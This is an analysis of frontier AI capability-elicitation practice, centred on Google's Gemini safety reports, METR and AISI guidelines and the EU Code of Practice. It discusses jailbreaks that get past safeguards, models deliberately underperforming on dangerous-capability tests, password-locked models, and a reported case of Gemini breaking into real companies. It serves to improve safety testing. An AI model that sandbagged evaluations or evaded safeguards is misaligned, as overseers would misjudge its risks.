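Google could reply that exact scores don't matter much if it adds safeguards early, as it has done. Gemini 3 Pro had safeguards against both hacking and CBRN misuse, although it had reached neither CCL and was below the CBRN alert threshold. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash also has enhanced safeguards in both areas, which make it substantially harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions).

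Early safeguards can absorb a large error. Let h be the harm a model would cause without safeguards, and b the share of it that the safeguards prevent. The remaining harm is

h(1 − b)

If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, a tenth of it remains. Even if the testers had underestimated h by a factor of ten, the remaining harm would be no greater than what they had expected without any safeguards.

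But Google also has to measure b by testing, and those tests can fall short too. Testers have to find the prompts that get past the safeguards, and attackers may try harder than they do. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, and h is ten times the estimate, the remaining harm is five times what Google expected from an unprotected model. The Gemini 4 Argon report has about eight pages on misuse safeguards, including tests of what they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Much of the effort should go into this work once a model is at or near a CCL.

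Safeguards on Google's own services don't help if someone steals the weights, and filters against misuse don't stop a model that pursues its own aims inside the company. Google still needs to know what the model can do to address both risks.

Harder tests give Google something to measure once models can pass the old ones, but if every model fails a test, it is hard to tell how close the next model is to passing. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed all 13 whole attacks. If Google had published how many stages the model completed in each attack, as AISI does for its simulated network, readers could have seen whether it usually failed at the first stage or the last. Partial scores would also make under-elicitation easier to notice, because changing the tools or the step limit can affect them long before the model completes a whole attack.

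For AI research, Google can also use evidence from its own work, which depends less on how hard a separate team of testers tried. In the Argon report, Google concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, though it is automating some parts of the work and humans remain involved.

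## Proposed and adopted standards for elicitation

Google's framework lets Google decide how much elicitation is "appropriate". Since 2024, evaluators, governments and an industry body have written documents meant to specify more exactly how hard testers should try, what a company should report and who should do the testing. Only the European Union's document is tied to a law.

### How hard testers should try

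METR (2024) published early, detailed guidelines in March 2024. As a minimum first step, testers should fine-tune the model enough that it follows instructions, uses tools properly and keeps working toward a goal. They should also give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its memory. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use whichever scores highest.

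The testers then run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them:

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test |
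| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and leave the rest |

Testers can stop practicing when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest is enough. After the final test, they read every run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

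These rules would have changed how Google scored some attempts. In the faulty-calculator challenge, Gemini 3 Pro accepted strange results because of what it assumed about "these environments". METR counts a wrong assumption about the context of a task as a spurious failure, so Google would have to fix the problem or count the run as a success. METR treats a run that ends early because of a wrong token or time limit the same way, and this might describe some of the older models' 40-step attempts.

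The guidelines are voluntary. METR released them as part of a "beta", version 0.1, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the types of failure behave as it expected. The stopping rule depends on judgment, so a company that wants a low score can call a spurious failure real. METR's safeguard is that an outsider can reread the transcripts and check the company's classification.

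In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute summarizes its checklist for testers. They set a baseline, run a pilot, keep training and test data apart, and report both the methods that helped and those that didn't. They also fix obvious failures and work through the prompting techniques that could raise the score. The institute uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of AI skill, subject knowledge and computing power. But the protocol is guidance for the institute's own staff, and it doesn't bind companies or set a minimum budget.

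In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more general advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network consists of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. The paper's main rule is to tune prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. This prevents overfitting, where a setup does well only on the questions used to build it. As a starting point, the paper recommends using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the other 20–30% for the final score.

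The advice is voluntary and leaves out agent tests, although the network says many of its practices apply to them. Google would be making a mistake if it applied the split literally to its 13 whole-attack challenges, because only three or four would be left for the final test. A model with a 30% chance of solving each challenge would fail all 13 about 1% of the time, but it would fail a full set of three 34% of the time. Google could keep most of the 13 for the final test by tuning its harness on the 50 single-skill challenges and one or two whole attacks. Overfitting is also less worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities, since it makes the model look more dangerous.

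The AI industry has been less specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) lists "proper elicitation of model capabilities" among the conditions for a valid result and recommends distinguishing a model's refusal to do a task from its inability to do it. The report describes what the forum's members do, so it is not binding, and it sets no minimum level of elicitation effort.

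It does give a sensible order for the tests. A company can first check whether the model lacks a skill that an attacker would need. If the model lacks none, the company should simulate large parts of an attack. Google did something similar with Gemini 3 Pro. The whole-attack challenges decided the verdict, so they most needed good elicitation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the most demanding standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text on severe risks, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A company that signs must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and minimize the risk of both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. The Code suggests fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting computing time,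 rate limits, scaffolds and tools.

The Code also requires testers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Their scaffolds and tools must match those that the company plans for the model or that people already use with similar models.

The Code requires companies to give testers enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower scores. Where appropriate, testers also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is an adequate testing period for most risks and methods. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin has to allow for under-elicitation.

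Under Google's framework, only a change in the model's abilities triggers a new assessment. The Code addresses this gap by requiring a company to update its report to the regulator if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Access to additional tools, more computing time and much better testing methods can all count as grounds for an update, so a new scaffold around an unchanged model could require one.

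The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to follow the Code. They can rely on its safety chapter to meet their duties under the Act (European Commission, 2025) or comply in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

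Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It released Gemini 3 Pro after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect but before enforcement began, and Gemini 4 Argon about two months after the enforcement date.

The Code's call for state-of-the-art elicitation is a much stronger commitment than "appropriate scaffolding". METR drew on the Code when it wrote a template for companies' safety frameworks, which calls for the same (METR, 2025). The commitment's main weakness is that someone has to know what the state of the art is, and the Code describes it only as going beyond best practice. A company also has to estimate how well attackers can elicit a model's capabilities, and it could assume a weak attacker.

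To catch this, the regulator would need staff who know how to elicit a model's capabilities themselves. When the experts who led the drafting handed over the chapter, they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that the EU's AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to track frontier AI developments.

### What companies should report

Under the Code, a company's report to the AI Office must describe how testers elicited the model, what access and resources they had, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples would show the office how the harness works in practice. Five are too few to reveal a rare failure, but the office can ask for more.

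The company doesn't have to publish this report and can send it to the regulator through a secure channel, so a detail missing from Google's public documents may be in the regulator's copy. It makes sense to keep hacking prompts private, but there is less reason to withhold the number of attempts, which outside researchers need and attackers can't do much with.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, covers what companies should report publicly about benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. On elicitation, a company should give the exact model version, the safeguards in place, any methods used to get around them, and enough detail for readers to judge the elicitation. STREAM doesn't cover tests of hacking agents or trials with novices, so it leaves out much of the testing behind Google's decisions.

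The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' publications with the Code's elicitation requirement. It found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google DeepMind's entry, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, run times and prompt engineering. It does not list helpful-only models, which the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI do.

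The Gemini 2.5 Pro entry divides 32 hours of AI research time into either 16 runs of two hours or 43 runs of 45 minutes. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported only the two-hour runs. The entry also gives 10 to 50 attempts for hacking, while Google later gave 100 for the same model. Google may have tested it again with more attempts, but readers can't tell from the two documents.

A comparison like this has no legal force, and companies get credit in it for mentioning a technique, however briefly they used it. A better indicator would compare how much they used each technique. The network of government institutes suggests recording every setting that testers tried, including those they dropped, and how each change affected the results. Google could publish a short version of this record for each risk domain.

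### Who should do the testing

The Code also requires outside evaluators, which helps because a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model. The requirement doesn't apply if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Outside evaluators should have the same quality of access, information and time as the company's own team.

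The type of access testers have limits what they can find. Testers who can only send prompts can improve the prompts and the scaffold. If they also have the model's full written reasoning and a helpful-only version of the model, they can tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that trains the model for them.

The time evaluators have matters just as much. In 2024, METR had about ten days to resolve the spurious failures it found in OpenAI's o1 models, which was too little time. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. Twenty business days would have roughly tripled its working time.

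After releasing a model, companies that sign the Code have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access could improve elicitation more than a short test before release, because outsiders would have months to build better scaffolds.

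Petrov and Volkov, who ran Palisade's hacking competitions, propose elicitation bounties, prizes for the outside teams that bring out the most ability in a model. METR's guidelines recommend a similar check, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's score.

The prize would have to be large enough to justify the work, and Google could easily afford that. The CAI team spent about 500 hours on its agent. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $50,000, so a team with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a prize of $200,000 to break even. The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours, and by the same calculation a prize of $6,800 would have been enough.

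Bounties have drawbacks too. The organizers have to show contestants some of the tasks, which can leak into training data, and they can't give a helpful-only model to everyone who signs up. So a bounty would work best on a released model, with public practice tasks and secret ones for the final score. RE-Bench would be easy to start with, because its tasks are already public.

Government testers can handle material that a public contest can't. The UK's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute has no regulations to enforce, so it relies on companies to cooperate.

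Companies' own safety commitments are a weak basis for a standard. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its latest safety index that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C overall.

### Google's reports against the checklist

Combining the standards gives 11 things a reader needs to know to judge a low score. This is how Google's public report on Gemini 3 Pro does on each:

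| Item | Mark | What Google published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Partly disclosed | Final version for some tests, a "similar earlier version" for others |
| Refusals removed | Absent | Nothing on whether testers used a helpful-only version |
| Scaffold | Partly disclosed | The steps in the hacking harness, but not its prompts or code |
| Tools | Partly disclosed | The agent's tools, but not the software on the test machines |
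| Attempts | Disclosed | 75 for hacking, 50 for stealth and situational awareness, 16 for AI research |
| Steps | Partly disclosed | A longer limit than before for hacking, but no number |
| Tokens | Absent | No budget or average use |
| Fine-tuning | Absent | Nothing on fine-tuning for the dangerous tasks |
| Staff time | Absent | No hours or number of testers |
| Evidence of a plateau | Absent | No scores at different levels of effort |
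| Failure analysis | Partly disclosed | The types of check, but not how many failures they found |

Google fully discloses one item, partly discloses five and leaves out five. The missing items matter most where Google relied on a model's failure, as it did with the whole-attack challenges and the weapons tests.

Google could supply most of the missing details in a few sentences without revealing anything useful to an attacker. If it follows the Code, it should already have described the elicitation and the testers' resources to the AI Office.

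Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests, so it at least partly discloses failure analysis. The headings aren't enough to grade the other items, because a page on elicitation could include a full table of budgets or only a general description. A page would have little room to record everything the testers tried.

### Cost and release dates

Thorough elicitation takes a lot of work, mainly because people have to read the results. If Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each of the 13 whole attacks, METR's rules would mean reading 975 failed runs. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person 325 hours, or about eight weeks. According to the iXBT article, 90 specialists assess Gemini's risks. If they split the reading, each would spend less than four hours on it. Software could do a first pass, as long as people checked a sample of its judgments.

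A small evaluator can't do this for every model, and the network of government institutes says it doesn't know which steps such groups should prioritize. The Code limits the burden by allowing lighter tests during development and exempting some models that are no riskier than one already judged safe. Its drafters expected the rules for the most advanced models to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Google can't convincingly object to the cost, though a university team fairly could.

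Release dates are a harder problem, because 20 business days is about a third of the three months between Google's releases of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A competitor that tests for one week can release its model three weeks earlier. A common legal minimum helps because no company then falls behind its competitors by testing for that long.

Much of the work can also start before the final model exists. Testers can build the scaffold on the previous model, tune it on an early version of the new one, and use the last few days to check that nothing important has changed. Google already runs some tests on earlier versions. Late training could change how the model works with the scaffold, so the final check should repeat the hardest failed tasks as well as general benchmarks.

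### The danger of building better attack tools

Effective elicitation for hacking produces a capable hacking agent. If Google published the agent, criminals could use it. If Google fine-tuned Gemini to attack networks, anyone who stole that version would have a more dangerous model than the ordinary one. Accidents like Gemini's break-ins at three real companies would also be more serious with stronger agents.

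This is a good reason to keep prompts, exploits and fine-tuned weights secret, but not to hide how many tokens an attempt used or whether fine-tuning raised the score. Google can publish those figures and show the rest to a regulator or to outside evaluators who meet security requirements, which the Code already provides for.

The argument for not building the tools at all is weaker. A capable attacker can build them anyway, and if the company never does, it won't know what safeguards it needs. But the company should protect the fine-tuned model at least as well as the original, delete it when testing ends and keep test machines off the internet. Working offline would rule out live web search, which Google gave Gemini 3 Pro, but a saved copy of relevant web pages would keep most of the benefit.

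### When to stop

Elicitation has no clear stopping point. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that even fine-tuning may fall short of a model's full ability. Examples written by people may teach a model human methods when it would do better with strange methods of its own. The model may also need more examples than the testers have. When scores stop rising, testers may therefore have reached only the limit of one technique.

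A standard can still define when testers have done enough. They could stop when extra effort adds little, such as when two doublings of the budget in a row each add less than one point. This rule works for scores that level off, but it can fail badly on all-or-nothing tasks. Every completed attack on AISI's simulated network took at least 30 million tokens, so testers who raised the budget from 5 million to 10 million and then 20 million would have seen no completions and stopped too early. They need to count partial progress, such as stages completed.

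The rule also fails when every doubling keeps adding the same amount, as AISI found over part of the range on its narrow hacking tasks. Then testers need to compare their budget with that of a particular attacker. Let k be the number of points each doubling adds, B the testers' budget and A the attacker's. The testers' score is too low by about

k × log₂(A / B)

Suppose each doubling of spending adds 3 points to the score, and an attacker can spend $1 million. If the testers spend $10,000, their score is about 20 points too low. If they spend $250,000, it's 6 points too low. Testers can therefore spend less than the attacker if they measure how fast the score rises with spending and add the estimated shortfall to the safety margin. The estimate becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate, and it covers only the kinds of effort they tried.

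METR suggests that testers check their whole procedure for other gaps by trying it on a password-locked model, in which someone has deliberately hidden an ability. If their usual methods can't recover that ability, they shouldn't put much trust in a low score from the real model.

For these standards to work, Google would have to specify the attacker's resources. Its CBRN threshold refers to people with "low to medium" resources, but its definition doesn't specify how much money, time or skill with AI that means. Simulating someone with $5,000 and a month of evenings requires a very different test from simulating a group with $1 million and a machine learning engineer. Google should choose the budget and the stopping rule before it sees the scores, so that a release date can't influence either.
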